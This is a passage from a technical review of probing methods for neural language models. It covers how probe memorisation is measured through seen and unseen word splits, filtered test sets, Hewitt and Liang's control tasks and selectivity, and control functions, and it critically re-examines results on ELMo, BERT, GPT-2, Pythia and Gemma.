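The training algorithm did not always converge, so Gao and colleagues treat these counts as a diagnostic rather than proof. They also used only the real labels, so their test does not show that random labels would have been separable too. A training set can be separable because the model represents the property well.

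The test scores suggest that good representations do not fully explain separability. HateXplain, a collection of posts labelled for hate speech, was separable at 26 of 28 layers. Yet linear probes with a tuned L2 penalty classified only 74 to 79 per cent of new posts correctly at the best layer of each of six language models. We would expect much higher scores if every perfectly separating boundary followed the real distinction between hateful and other posts.

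Training can make probes look too good in high-dimensional spaces, so Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used *manifold capacity*, a measure that does not depend on training a probe. It is defined as $2/N^*$, where $N^*$ is the number of dimensions a randomly chosen subspace needs for the two classes to remain linearly separable when the activations are projected onto it. Classes that are easy to tell apart therefore have a high capacity.

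Chun and colleagues used 256 examples in a space of thousands of dimensions, where a linear probe could fit any labelling of them. Cover's formula gives an $N^*$ of about 128, half the number of examples, for random labels and points in general position. A much smaller $N^*$ means that the classes differ in a way that is easy to find, and not just that the space has enough dimensions to fit any labelling.

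In one task, a language model evaluated nested logical expressions step by step, such as "(True and False) or (True xor True)". The capacity for a sub-expression's value peaked just before the model wrote that value down, then fell back to its usual level. It rose again, though less, when the model needed the value for a later step. But a trained linear probe's accuracy stayed high long after the computation. Chun and colleagues therefore distinguish information that is merely retrievable from information the model has prepared for use.

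The high probe accuracy need not be due to memorisation. Once the model has written the value, the value is part of its input, and later activations may well encode it. Capacity also describes only the 256 examples, with no test set, so it does not measure whether a boundary would work on new ones.

### Comparing seen and unseen words

One way to measure memorisation directly is to compare a probe's accuracy on words in its training data with its accuracy on words that are not. But seen words tend to be common and unseen ones rare, so the two groups may differ in difficulty anyway. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* solves this by splitting the training sentences randomly into two halves and training the probe on only one. Words that occur only in that half count as seen, and words that occur only in the other half count as unseen. Because the split is random,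 the groups are comparable, and any gap in accuracy between them on the test sentences should come from the probe's training.

The researchers, at Charles University in Prague, applied this to part-of-speech tags in a network that translates Czech into English. They probed both its word embeddings, which have one vector per word type, and the output of its encoder, whose vectors depend on the whole sentence. The gap between seen and unseen words, in percentage points, was:

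| Probe and representation | 50 training sentences | 1,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, encoder output | 3.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| MLP, encoder output | 4.4 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Linear, word embeddings | 24.1 | 14.2 | 5.4 |
| MLP, word embeddings | 21.8 | 7.9 | 4.1 |

The gap was much larger for the word embeddings, and it shrank as the training set grew. On the encoder output, the linear probe eventually did as well on unseen words as on seen ones, while the MLP did not. So linear probes can memorise, but not always to a measurable extent.

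The researchers conclude that the stronger probe memorises more, but their figures support this only for the encoder output. On the word embeddings, the linear probe had the larger gap between seen and unseen words at every training set size. Trained on 30,000 sentences, the MLP scored 98.4 per cent on seen words and 94.2 on unseen ones, compared with 93.5 and 88.0 for the linear probe. The MLP's smaller gap probably means that it found a better rule for unseen words, not that it could store less. The gap measures how much a probe's score depends on having seen a word, which is different from the probe's capacity.

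The method also covers mainly rare words. A word that occurs in ten training sentences has only about a one in a thousand chance of falling entirely into a given half, and a word like *the* never will. The results therefore leave out the frequent words, where a lookup table helps most. The researchers argue that memorising these words may be sensible for the translation network too, since frequent words tend to behave irregularly, but they acknowledge that this memorisation should still be measurable.

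Gao and colleagues ran a similar check on factual statements by putting all statements about the same subject into either the training set or the test set. Averaged over six language models, their linear probe scored 85.8 per cent at the best layer, compared with 84.3 per cent under an ordinary split, so it evidently did not rely on having seen the subjects before. Memorising subjects only helps if statements about the same subject tend to have the same label. If a dataset contains both a true and a false statement about Paris, a probe that has stored "true" for Paris will get the false one wrong, which might also explain the slightly higher score with new subjects.

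### Removing the repeated items

In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) removed the memorisable items from the test data. They examined 17 commonly used probing datasets and compared the language models BERT and RoBERTa with copies with random weights. A random copy has learned nothing about grammar, but its vectors still differ from word to word, so a probe can use them to memorise each word's label. In earlier studies, probes on random networks had often done nearly as well as probes on trained ones, which cast doubt on probing as a method.

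They describe an item as solvable by exact memorisation if it occurs in the training data with only one label. By their count, 97.11 per cent of the test tokens for part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank are solvable this way, and 89.73 per cent on the English Web Treebank. These figures look too high for that description. A dictionary should get all such tokens right, yet the dictionary in *Pareto Probing* reached only 86 per cent on the English Web Treebank. The count is probably closer to the share of test words that occur in the training data at all. If so, the filtered test set consists mostly of unseen words.

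On the Penn Treebank, removing these items leaves about 1,600 of the 56,684 test tokens. The scores on the full test set below follow from the relative drops that Ray Choudhury and Kalra report:

| Probe | Test set | Trained BERT (%) | Random BERT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | full | 96.8 | 66.0 |
| Linear | filtered | 83.3 | 24.8 |
| MLP | full | 97.1 | 82.9 |
| MLP | filtered | 84.3 | 48.8 |

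With the MLP, trained BERT led random BERT by 14 points on the full test set and by 35 points after filtering. The probe on random BERT had depended heavily on words it had seen before, while the probe on trained BERT still tagged most of the remaining words correctly. Trained BERT's vectors must therefore have contained information that generalises across words. Filtering reduced accuracy more for random BERT than for trained BERT in 11 of the 17 datasets.

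Ray Choudhury and Kalra argue that much of the apparent success of random networks came from repeated items in the test data, and that an ordinary probe is good enough once those items are removed. The evidence is strong for memorisation. But filtering out repeated items does not show whether a probe computes the property itself, and trained vectors may give such a probe more useful inputs.

On some tasks, filtering did not separate trained from random networks. On a set of difficult pronouns, linear probes on both kinds of network got about half of the two-way choices right, which is no better than guessing. On the task of deciding whether two words in the Penn Treebank are grammatically linked, the linear probe scored 64.5 per cent on trained BERT and 63.1 per cent on random BERT, while the MLP scored 86.7 and 80.1 per cent. The linear probe may have done poorly because Ray Choudhury and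 Kalra averaged the vectors of the two words. A linear probe on an average can only add up a separate score for each word, so it cannot detect whether the words fit together unless the network has already encoded this in one of the vectors.

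## Control tasks: measuring what a probe can learn by itself

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang tested probes by changing the task instead of comparing a trained network with a random copy. They kept ELMo and its sentences but replaced the part-of-speech tags with random labels, which ELMo could not have learned. Any accuracy above chance on those labels must come from the probe's own training. They called this a *control task*. Their results concern a model that is now long out of date, but researchers still use the method.

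### Building a control task

The researcher first draws a random label for every word type in the corpus. For part-of-speech tagging, the label is one of the same 45 tags that the real task uses. If $C(v)$ is the label drawn for word type $v$, then the control label of a token $x_i$ is

$$y_i = C(x_i)$$

so every token of a type gets the same label in every sentence. The researcher then trains a fresh probe of the same design on the same vectors, with these labels in place of the real ones, and measures its accuracy on held-out sentences. The difference between the two accuracies is the selectivity:

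$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang drew the labels in proportion to how often each tag occurs in the real data, which keeps the label frequencies of the two tasks similar. The frequencies don't match exactly, because a rare tag becomes common if it is assigned to *the*, but Hewitt and Liang say the exact distribution isn't crucial.

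They illustrate the method with two five-token sentences. The numbers stand for tags:

| Sentence 1 | The | cat | ran | quickly | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tag | determiner | noun | past-tense verb | adverb | end mark |
| Control label | 10 | 37 | 10 | 15 | 3 |

| Sentence 2 | The | dog | ran | after | ! |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tag | determiner | noun | past-tense verb | preposition | end mark |
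| Control label | 10 | 15 | 10 | 42 | 42 |

*The* and *ran* each keep the same label from one sentence to the next. Otherwise the labels follow no pattern. The two nouns have different labels, and *dog* has the same label as *quickly*.

Suppose we train a probe on the first sentence and test it on the second. On the real task, it may label *dog* correctly, because the vectors for *dog* and *cat* may share features that mark them as nouns. On the control task, the label of *cat* gives no information about the label of *dog*. The probe can label *The* and *ran* correctly if it can identify those words and has stored their labels, but it will do no better than chance on the other three.

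### Why the labels need both structure and randomness

One of the two properties Hewitt and Liang require of a control task is *randomness*, which means that the label of each word type is drawn independently of all the others. Stanford NLP explains that no representation can then have learned the task in advance. A language model may well group nouns together while learning to predict text, but nothing in that training would lead it to group the words that are later assigned the label 10.

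*Structure* means that the word type fully determines the label. Without it, no probe could do well on held-out data. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes trained on 13 language models sorted inputs into three classes with accuracies between 69 and 91 per cent. The researchers then shuffled the labels across individual examples, which left them random and unstructured, and retrained the probes. Average accuracy fell to 33.2 per cent, the level expected from guessing. The researchers took this as evidence that the probes depend on meaningful labels. It does suggest that nothing in the set-up lets a probe score well regardless of the labels. But it is weak evidence about the probes' capacity, because even a probe that had memorised every training example could not have scored higher on held-out data.

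Labels that are random for each example can still reveal capacity through accuracy on the training data. Hewitt and Liang cite a 2017 study by Zhang and colleagues that used such labels to show that neural networks can fit pure noise. A control task measures how much memorised labels can contribute to a score on new sentences, which is closer to the worry about probes.

The structure in a control task can also come from position rather than word type. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes the internal states of language models at successive points in their step-by-step reasoning. Such a probe might score well just by recognising a state's position in the chain. One of the controls therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label, so a probe can only learn the labels by recovering the position.

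### The highest possible control score

Even a perfect memory cannot supply the label of a word that was not in the training data. If a share $s$ of the evaluation tokens belongs to word types seen in training, and guessing is right with probability $c$, the best possible control accuracy is

$$s + (1-s)\,c$$

In the five-token example, $s$ is two fifths, so a probe trained only on the first sentence can reach 40 per cent accuracy on the second, plus whatever it gains by guessing.

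On the Penn Treebank the limit is much higher. In *TnT*, Brants (2000) split the treebank's newspaper text ten times into 90 per cent for training and 10 per cent for testing. On average, 2.9 per cent of the test tokens were words that had not appeared in the training text. Hewitt and Liang split the text differently, but their limit is probably also around 97 per cent. This supports the suspicion that Ray Choudhury and Kalra's similar count of memorisable tokens included every word seen in training.

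A control task does not measure memorisation when no type occurs in both the training and the test data. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) had this problem with linear probes on Pythia, a family of small language models. Some of the probes predicted a number, such as how common a token or a pair of tokens is, and were tested only on tokens or pairs that had not appeared in training. The paper scored these probes by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. The control probes always scored below zero, so subtracting their scores made the selectivity higher than the real probe's own score.

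### Part-of-speech results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on the vectors of ELMo's first layer with no L2 penalty or other regularisation. MLP-1 and MLP-2 have one and two hidden layers of 1,000 units each:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Control labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP-1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP-2 | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |

Replacing the linear probe with MLP-1 raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the control labels. On the 40,117 tokens of the evaluation data, MLP-1 got about 40 more real tags and more than 8,600 more control labels right. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the MLP's small advantage on the real task may come from its greater expressivity and not from anything ELMo represents.

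The control labels are harder for a linear probe because it scores each label with a single weighted sum. The sum for label 10 has to be high for *The*, *ran* and every other word that happened to draw a 10, although these words have nothing in common. For the real noun tag, the sum can rely largely on a few features that most nouns share. An MLP can use different hidden units for different groups of words and then add up the results. It also has far more weights in which to store labels. MLP-2 has nearly twice as many weights as MLP-1 but scored only 0.4 points higher on the control labels. Both MLPs were already within about five points of the limit set by unseen words.

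Hewitt and Liang note that linear probes also have a significant capacity for memorisation. They used selectivity to search for better settings for every type of probe, such as smaller hidden layers.

The control score shows how well a probe of this design can do by memorising, not how much the probe trained on real tags did memorise. The two probes are trained separately, and the one trained on real tags may have memorised very little, because it had an easier way to get them right. The linear probe's selectivity of 26.0 therefore does not mean that 26 points of its accuracy come from ELMo and the other 71.2 from memorisation. When the control score is 92.8 per cent, a score of 97.3 on the real tags is weak evidence on its own, since the probe could have reached most of that accuracy with stored labels. A low control score makes memorisation of this kind a less likely explanation.

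Hewitt and Liang measured all these scores on the treebank's development set, which they also used to decide when to stop training. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) repeated the MLP-2 experiment with the same code but scored it on the test set. They got 97.5 per cent on the real tags and 91.9 per cent on the control labels, so the pattern does not depend on scoring with the development set.

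### A control task for dependency edges

The second real task was to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on, its *parent*. In "The Ways and Means Committee will hold a hearing on the bill next Tuesday", the parent of *Committee* is *hold*, and the parent of *a* is *hearing*. The answer is a position in the sentence, so a control task cannot assign each word type a random number. A type assigned the number 12 would have no valid answer in a five-word sentence.

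Hewitt and Liang instead gave each type one of three rules, drawn with equal probability: attach to yourself, attach to the first word, or attach to the last word, with punctuation marks counting as words. These rules work in a sentence of any length. In their example, some of the words drew the following:

| Word | Real parent | Rule drawn | Control parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | hold | self | Committee |
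| will | hold | last | . |
| a | hearing | first | The |
| hearing | hold | last | . |
| on | hearing | self | on |

The simplest probe for this task is *bilinear*. It scores each word $j$ as a possible parent of word $i$ by computing $h_j^\top A h_i$, where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the words' vectors and $A$ is a matrix of weights, and it picks the word with the highest score. For a fixed word $i$, the score is a weighted sum of the entries of $h_j$. The MLPs take the two vectors concatenated. None of the probes receives a word's position as a separate input, so to follow the rule "attach to the last word", a probe has to identify *hearing* from one vector and the end of the sentence from the other.

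| Probe | Real edges (%) | Control edges (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| MLP-1 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| MLP-2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

The paper's text reports a selectivity of 16.7 for the bilinear probe without regularisation, but its results table lists that figure for a version trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the input.

MLP-1 did better on the made-up edges than on the real ones. This is plausible because a control edge depends only on the word's type and on where the sentence begins and ends, while a real edge depends on the grammar of the whole sentence. The control task also has only three rules to choose from, compared with 45 tags in part-of-speech tagging, which may partly explain why selectivity was so much lower here. The two tasks' selectivities are not directly comparable.

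Wang and colleagues saw the same effect more recently. They probed Pythia throughout its training, on tasks that included predicting the distance between a word and its parent and the number of steps from the word to the root of the sentence's tree. Selectivity was negative on both of these tasks at every checkpoint. Their explanation is that word identity is easy to read from the activations, whereas these two properties depend more on the sentence than on the word. Selectivity still rose steadily during training, so they could use it to find when the model improved fastest, but they advise caution in interpreting their results for these two tasks.

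Unlike in part-of-speech tagging, the MLPs clearly outperformed the bilinear probe on the real task, scoring 92.3 and 93.9 per cent compared with 89.0. Hewitt and Liang took this to mean that some of ELMo's information about syntax is not available to a bilinear probe. They accept that a researcher might choose an MLP for such a task, provided the researcher considers selectivity when choosing its settings. We cannot tell from their numbers whether the extra correct edges came from ELMo or from the MLP.

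### Which layer of ELMo knows parts of speech?

Several studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, which suggests that the first layer represents them better. Hewitt and Liang tested this with control tasks. They also included a network in which the two layers had random weights but still received ELMo's trained word vectors, so that it mixed information between words without having learned how. In the table below, the control scores are the real scores minus the reported selectivities:

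| Representation | Linear: real | Linear: control | Linear: selectivity | MLP-1: real | MLP-1: control | MLP-1: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

With the linear probe, the first layer scores 0.6 points higher on accuracy, but the second scores 5.4 points higher on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity, a strong clue to its part of speech, may be easier to extract from the first layer because that layer is closer to the input. A probe on the first layer could then score higher on accuracy by relying more on word identity, even if the second layer represents parts of speech just as well.

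Voita and Titov's results fit this explanation. They included layer 0, ELMo's context-free word vectors. MLP-2's accuracy on the random control labels was 96.3 per cent at layer 0, 91.9 at layer 1 and 89.4 at layer 2, so word identity gets harder to extract with distance from the input. At layer 0 the probe was less accurate on the real tags, at 93.7 per cent, than on the control labels, because the real tags sometimes depend on context, which these vectors lack.

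This makes the explanation plausible but does not prove it. Control scores measure how easily a probe can extract word identity when it has to, not how much the probe trained on real tags relied on it. Selectivity therefore weakens the case for layer 1 but provides little evidence for layer 2. According to Stanford NLP's account, the result "merely reopens the question" of which layer is better. The accuracy gap is also small. Voita and Titov found that, for MLP-2, the leading layer depended on the random seed that sets the probe's initial weights. Layer 1 led by 97.48 to 97.31 per cent with one seed, and layer 2 led by 97.48 to 97.38 per cent with another.

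MLP-1 scored 97.1 per cent on the random layers and 97.0 on ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone gives no sign that training taught the second layer anything about parts of speech. But word identity was harder to extract from the second layer, by about 10 points for the linear probe and 7 for the MLP. If a probe does equally well with less access to word identity, something else in the vectors must make up the difference, and Hewitt and Liang infer that ELMo's second layer does encode parts of speech. This seems right, though the MLP could still extract a lot about word identity from that layer, where it learned 88.2 per cent of the random labels.

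An experiment that Zhang and Bowman published in 2018 independently supports this. They also found that word identities were easiest to recover from untrained networks. When they gave the probes less training data for part-of-speech tagging, the trained networks clearly outperformed the untrained ones. A small training set leaves more words unseen, which makes memorised labels less useful.

On dependency edges, the case for the second layer is weaker:

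| Representation | Bilinear: real | Bilinear: selectivity | MLP-1: real | MLP-1: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random layers | 79.9 | −4.3 | 86.5 | −9.0 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 89.7 | 6.7 | 92.5 | −1.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 84.5 | 6.2 | 89.5 | 1.4 |

Hewitt and Liang write that the second layer was more selective for every probe on both tasks, but by these figures the bilinear probe was slightly less selective on that layer. With that probe, the first layer also led by 5.2 points on real edges, and this gap is much harder to attribute to chance than the one in part-of-speech tagging. Here even accuracy alone separates both trained layers from the random ones, probably because knowing only the words does not help a probe much in finding their parents.

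### What kind of mistakes the probes make

Probes with nearly the same accuracy can still make different mistakes. To look for such differences, Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear probes and ten MLP-1 probes on the real part-of-speech tags and examined by hand which tags each type of probe confused.

The MLPs were slightly better than the linear probes on many tags. Their largest gain by far was in telling adjectives from nouns in front of another noun. In "rental equipment", for instance, the treebank labels *rental* as an adjective, but the linear probes classified it as a noun. The distinction is subtle because English also puts nouns in that position.

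The linear probes were substantially better at recognising singular proper nouns. The MLPs often labelled these as plural if they ended in *-s*, as in "Environmental Systems Co.", "Cara Operations Co." and "Dataproducts". Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP separately detects that a word looks plural and that it is a proper noun, then combines these into "plural proper noun", which ELMo itself may not have done. If so, the MLP's output is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's, and Hewitt and Liang see this as an example of how less selective probes may be less faithful to the model.

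They present this as a hypothesis and did not test it. It also needs refinement, because a linear probe can make the same combination. Unlike XOR, "looks plural *and* is a proper noun" does not need a hidden layer, since the score for the plural tag can add the two features. The MLP would have to be more likely than the linear probe to combine them, and the error analysis does not explain why it would be. The gain on adjectives is just as ambiguous. The MLP may have found a distinction that ELMo encodes non-linearly, or it may have learned from the training data that the treebank usually labels *rental* as an adjective.

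## Where control tasks mislead, and how they are adapted

A control score depends on the representation as well as the probe, although it is meant to measure only the probe. No network can have learned the random labels in advance, but a probe can only apply a stored label if it can identify the word from the representation. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe, with the same design each time, got 71.2 per cent of the random labels right on ELMo's first layer and 65.2 per cent on the second.

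A probe's control score also depends on how well its input identifies each word. At one extreme, a linear probe on one-hot vectors can store a label for every word in the training data, so its control score is as high as it can be when the labels of unseen words can only be guessed. At the other, if a network's vectors record only a word's part of speech, all nouns share one vector. No probe of any size can then give *dog* and *cat* different labels, so even a huge MLP has a low control score. Its selectivity makes it look more trustworthy than the linear probe, but only because its input doesn't identify the word. A rise in selectivity between layers or networks can therefore mean that the representation encodes parts of speech better, or just that it encodes word identity worse.

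### The same methods on a trained and a random GPT-2

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran into this problem in *Probing via Prompting* while testing a new way of probing. They gave GPT-2 a sentence followed by the word to be tagged, and read its answer from the next token instead of training a classifier on its activations. New tokens stood for the tags. They trained only a prefix of 200 vectors, placed in front of the text to steer the model towards the task.

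They compared prompting with a linear probe and an MLP, on trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. For the control task, each distinct word got a random tag:

| Method | Trained: real (%) | Trained: control (%) | Trained: selectivity | Random: real (%) | Random: control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
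| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Control scores depend on the network as well as the probe. The MLP's control score was 24 points lower on the random copy of GPT-2 than on the trained one, and the linear probe's was 13 points lower. But in Hewitt and Liang's experiment, control scores were higher on random layers than on ELMo's trained ones. The results probably differ because those random layers still received ELMo's trained word vectors, whereas the random GPT-2 had no trained weights.

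Selectivity and the random network also lead to opposite conclusions about prompting. Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods on the trained model, but on the random network its accuracy is barely above the 12.6 per cent achieved by always choosing the most common tag. Li and colleagues put more trust in the random network and conclude that prompting learns little by itself. But the random network is a weak test of prompting, which does its computing inside GPT-2, because randomising the weights disables the probe as well as removing what GPT-2 has learned. On the trained model, the prefix got GPT-2 to reproduce three quarters of the random tags, which it cannot have learned before, so prompting can evidently memorise when the network works.

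Control scores don't always vary this much. Wang and colleagues trained linear probes on Pythia at 19 points in its training, the earliest after a single step, and the control scores changed very little compared with the real ones. So for many of their tasks, the selectivity curve is nearly the real-score curve shifted by a constant.

### Randomising the network or its vectors

Researchers can also keep the real labels and randomise the representation. Zhang and Bowman did this with untrained networks in 2018, a year before control tasks. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on a trained network and an untrained copy, and attributes the difference in accuracy to what the network learned.

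This comparison has the same weakness as selectivity. If words are harder to recognise in the untrained network, the difference exaggerates how much training taught the network about the property. In the GPT-2 experiment, the linear probe's accuracy on real tags was 51 points lower with the random copy. Its control score was also 13 points lower, so some of the 51-point drop is probably due to words being harder to recognise.

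Pimentel and colleagues, who had rejected Hewitt and Liang's dichotomy, proposed a *control function*, which randomises the vectors directly. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, describe it as a random function $c$ applied to the representation $R$. The quantity of interest is the gain, which is how much more information the original vectors carry about the label $T$ than the randomised ones do:

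$$\text{gain} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R))$$

Since $c(R)$ is computed from $R$, it cannot carry more information about the label than $R$ does, so the true gain is never negative. But researchers cannot compute either amount of information, so they estimate the gain by subtracting the probe's loss on $R$ from its loss on $c(R)$.

That estimate can be negative. In the Basque results described earlier, the best probe had a loss of 0.29 on fastText vectors and 0.36 on BERT's. If BERT is lossless, a word's fastText vector can be computed from BERT's vectors, so fastText can serve as $c(R)$. The estimated gain is then −0.07, although the true gain cannot be below zero. The estimate is wrong because the probes did not extract all the information in BERT's vectors.

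### Are the two controls equivalent?

Zhu and Rudzicz argue that control tasks and control functions amount to the same thing. They start from the two formulas that Pimentel and colleagues used, for mutual information and for a probe's loss, and combine them:

$$\text{loss} = H(T) - I(T;R) + \text{KL}$$

The labels fix the entropy $H(T)$, so a low loss can come from a large $I(T;R)$, which means the vectors carry a lot of information about the label, or from a small KL term, which means the probe's probabilities are close to the true ones. Zhu and Rudzicz treat the second case as the probe learning the task, and conclude that Hewitt and Liang's dichotomy is valid after all.

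The XOR example shows where this is right. There $H(T)$ and $I(T;R)$ are both one bit, so a probe's loss equals its KL term, and the two probes' losses differ only because their KL terms do. The KL term is one bit for the linear probe and can be made arbitrarily close to zero for the MLP.

But in the network that also stores $a$ XOR $b$, the linear probe's KL term can be just as small as the MLP's. A small KL term can mean that the probe learned to compute the label or that the network had already computed it, and we can't tell which from the formula.

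To compare the two controls, write $T'$ for the control label and $\text{KL}'$ for the probe's KL term on the control task. Selectivity measured by loss is then

$$\text{loss}' - \text{loss} = \big[H(T') - H(T)\big] + \big[I(T;R) - I(T';R)\big] + \big[\text{KL}' - \text{KL}\big]$$

For a given representation and set of labels, the first two brackets are constant, so only $\text{KL}' - \text{KL}$ affects the choice between probes. The estimated gain from a control function has the same form, but with $\text{KL}'$ replaced by the KL term for predicting the real labels from randomised vectors. The two criteria rank probes identically if the two control terms differ only by a constant.

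Zhu and Rudzicz get this result by assuming perfect randomisation, meaning that the control labels are independent of the vectors and the randomised vectors are independent of the real labels. The only thing to learn in either control is then how common each label is.

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks do not satisfy this assumption. The labels are drawn at random without using the vectors, but the probe trains on one fixed draw, in which the word determines the label and can largely be identified from its vector. If the labels were independent of the vectors, no probe could do better than guessing, yet the linear probe got most of them right and the MLP did much better still. Selectivity was designed to measure this difference between probes. If the assumption held, $\text{KL}'$ would be practically the same for every probe, so selectivity would rank probes just as their loss on the real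 labels does.

The experiments do not support the claim. Zhu and Rudzicz trained MLP probes on multilingual BERT with more than 10,000 combinations of settings, then ranked them by selectivity, measured in accuracy, and by gain, measured in loss. The Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They call this high agreement because it is similar to the correlation between the accuracy and loss versions of the same criterion. But those correlations were only 0.06 to 0.18, which mainly suggests that accuracy and loss rank probes very differently. They do not report the comparison their proof is about, between selectivity and gain when both are measured in loss.

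They advised using a control to help choose probes, rather than relying on the loss alone. This is sensible even if the two controls are not equivalent.

### When no word occurs in both training and test data

Selectivity no longer measures memorisation when the training and test data share no word types. The probe cannot infer a new word's random label from the labels of other words, so its control score only measures how well it guesses.

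In the study by Wang and colleagues, this affected the probes for statistics of token pairs and triples, such as how likely a token is to follow the previous one. They trained on 80 per cent of the pairs and tested on the 451 of the 1,035 held-out pairs whose two tokens had both occurred in the training data. A probe on the real task can do well on a new pair because what it has learned about each token still applies, but this doesn't help on the control task, where the target is a random number drawn for the whole pair and unrelated to either token.

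The control scores were negative because of how $R^2$ is defined: one minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the true values $y$. If the predictions $\hat{y}$ are unrelated to the true values and have the same average, the mean squared error is $\text{Var}(y) + \text{Var}(\hat{y})$, so

$$R^2 = -\frac{\text{Var}(\hat{y})}{\text{Var}(y)}$$

A control probe that always predicts the average scores zero. One that has fitted a lot of noise makes widely varying predictions and scores far below zero, which raises the selectivity. With this kind of split, the measure rewards overfitting, which it is meant to penalise. On some of the tasks, selectivity exceeded 1, the score of a perfect probe.

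The raw score on new pairs is the better measure here. The choice hardly affects Wang and colleagues' main results, because they used selectivity only to find when a property's decodability rose fastest. They compared that time with the first peak of another measure, which is how much more strongly the gradients of the model's training loss align with the real probe's directions than with the control probe's. Using raw scores instead of selectivity changed the order of these two events for one of twelve tasks in each of their two models.

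Two of their three dependency tasks had negative selectivity for a different reason. The training and test data shared words, and the random labels were easier to predict than the real ones. Negative selectivity in such a case does not show that the activations lack grammatical information.

### A control that measures guessing

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, deliberately combined a control task with separate training and test inputs. The study is about function vectors, which make a language model carry out a task, such as naming a country's capital, when added to its activations. In some cases this worked even though applying the model's output layer directly to the activations of earlier layers did not produce the answer. Nadaf used MLP probes with 1,024 hidden units to check whether those activations encoded the answer non-linearly.

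The experiment covered 12 tasks and every other layer of six models, for a total of 1,272 combinations, each with a real probe and a control probe. Every input appeared in eight differently worded prompts, and all eight went into the same set, either training or test. The control gave each input a random answer from the same task and used that answer in all eight prompts. To pass, a real probe had to include the right answer in its top ten guesses for at least 10 per cent of the test prompts, and to beat the control by at least five points.

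Of the probes, 591 fitted their training data almost perfectly, ranking the right answer in the top ten at least 95 per cent of the time. On new inputs, 426 of these (72 per cent) did so less than 10 per cent of the time. Nadaf describes this as the kind of memorisation that control tasks were designed to detect. But the new inputs exposed it, and comparing training and test scores would have been enough to detect it.

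Many of the failures may also be weak evidence about the models. In a task like forming the past tense, almost every verb has its own answer, so the correct answer to a test item may never have been correct for any training item. A probe that has never been trained to output *sang* has little chance of producing it. On the base version of Gemma-2-9B, the past-tense probes never ranked the right answer in their top ten, while the model's own output layer did so for 67 per cent of prompts at the best layer.

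The control measures how well a probe can score by guessing. When the task was to name a word's first letter, ten random guesses from 26 letters would include the right one 38 per cent of the time. On the instruction-tuned Gemma, the control scored 35 per cent and the real probe 91, which is good evidence that the probe found information about the letter. For an object's colour, the real probes scored between 82 and 88 per cent, but the controls scored between 88 and 99, because there are so few colours that ten guesses cover most of them. Without the control, Nadaf would have counted colour as decodable in all six models.

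Nadaf takes the colour result to mean that the probes recovered nothing specific to the object. The test cannot show this, because the control scored above 95 per cent on three of the six models, and even a perfect probe could not have beaten it by the required five points. For other tasks that threshold is rather low. Each task has about 90 inputs, with 18 in the test set, so getting one more of those right in all eight prompts adds 5.6 points.

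### A study that does without control tasks

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, argue that control tasks do not apply to their experiment. They ask why language models are bad at counting letters, as in "The number of p's in apple is". For each letter, they trained linear probes to predict how often it occurs in a word. At the word's last token, the probes were right more than 80 per cent of the time in most layers of every model.

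They give three reasons for leaving out the control. No test word appears in the training set, so memorised answers should be useless. The number of p's cannot be worked out from a token's identity without some information about its spelling. And a linear probe has little capacity to memorise.

The first reason is mostly right, and a standard control task would have told them little. But different words can be nearly the same. *Distribution* and *distributions* contain the same number of i's, and a probe that has stored the answer for one will probably get the other right if their vectors are similar. Long words also consist of several tokens, and at the word level Datta and colleagues separated whole words, not tokens. A probe could learn how many i's a common ending contains and use this for new words with that ending. This design therefore makes memorisation less likely, but not "structurally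 impossible" as they claim.

One could adapt a control to this case by drawing a random number for each token and labelling every word with the sum of its tokens' numbers. The probe's score on new words would measure how much it can gain from memorising word parts.

Their strongest evidence comes from probes on individual tokens, tested on tokens they weren't trained on. In Qwen2.5-3B, these probes were right more than 90 per cent of the time in the early layers. The argument from linearity is weaker, because Hewitt and Liang's linear probe learned most of its random labels.

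### Readable is not the same as used

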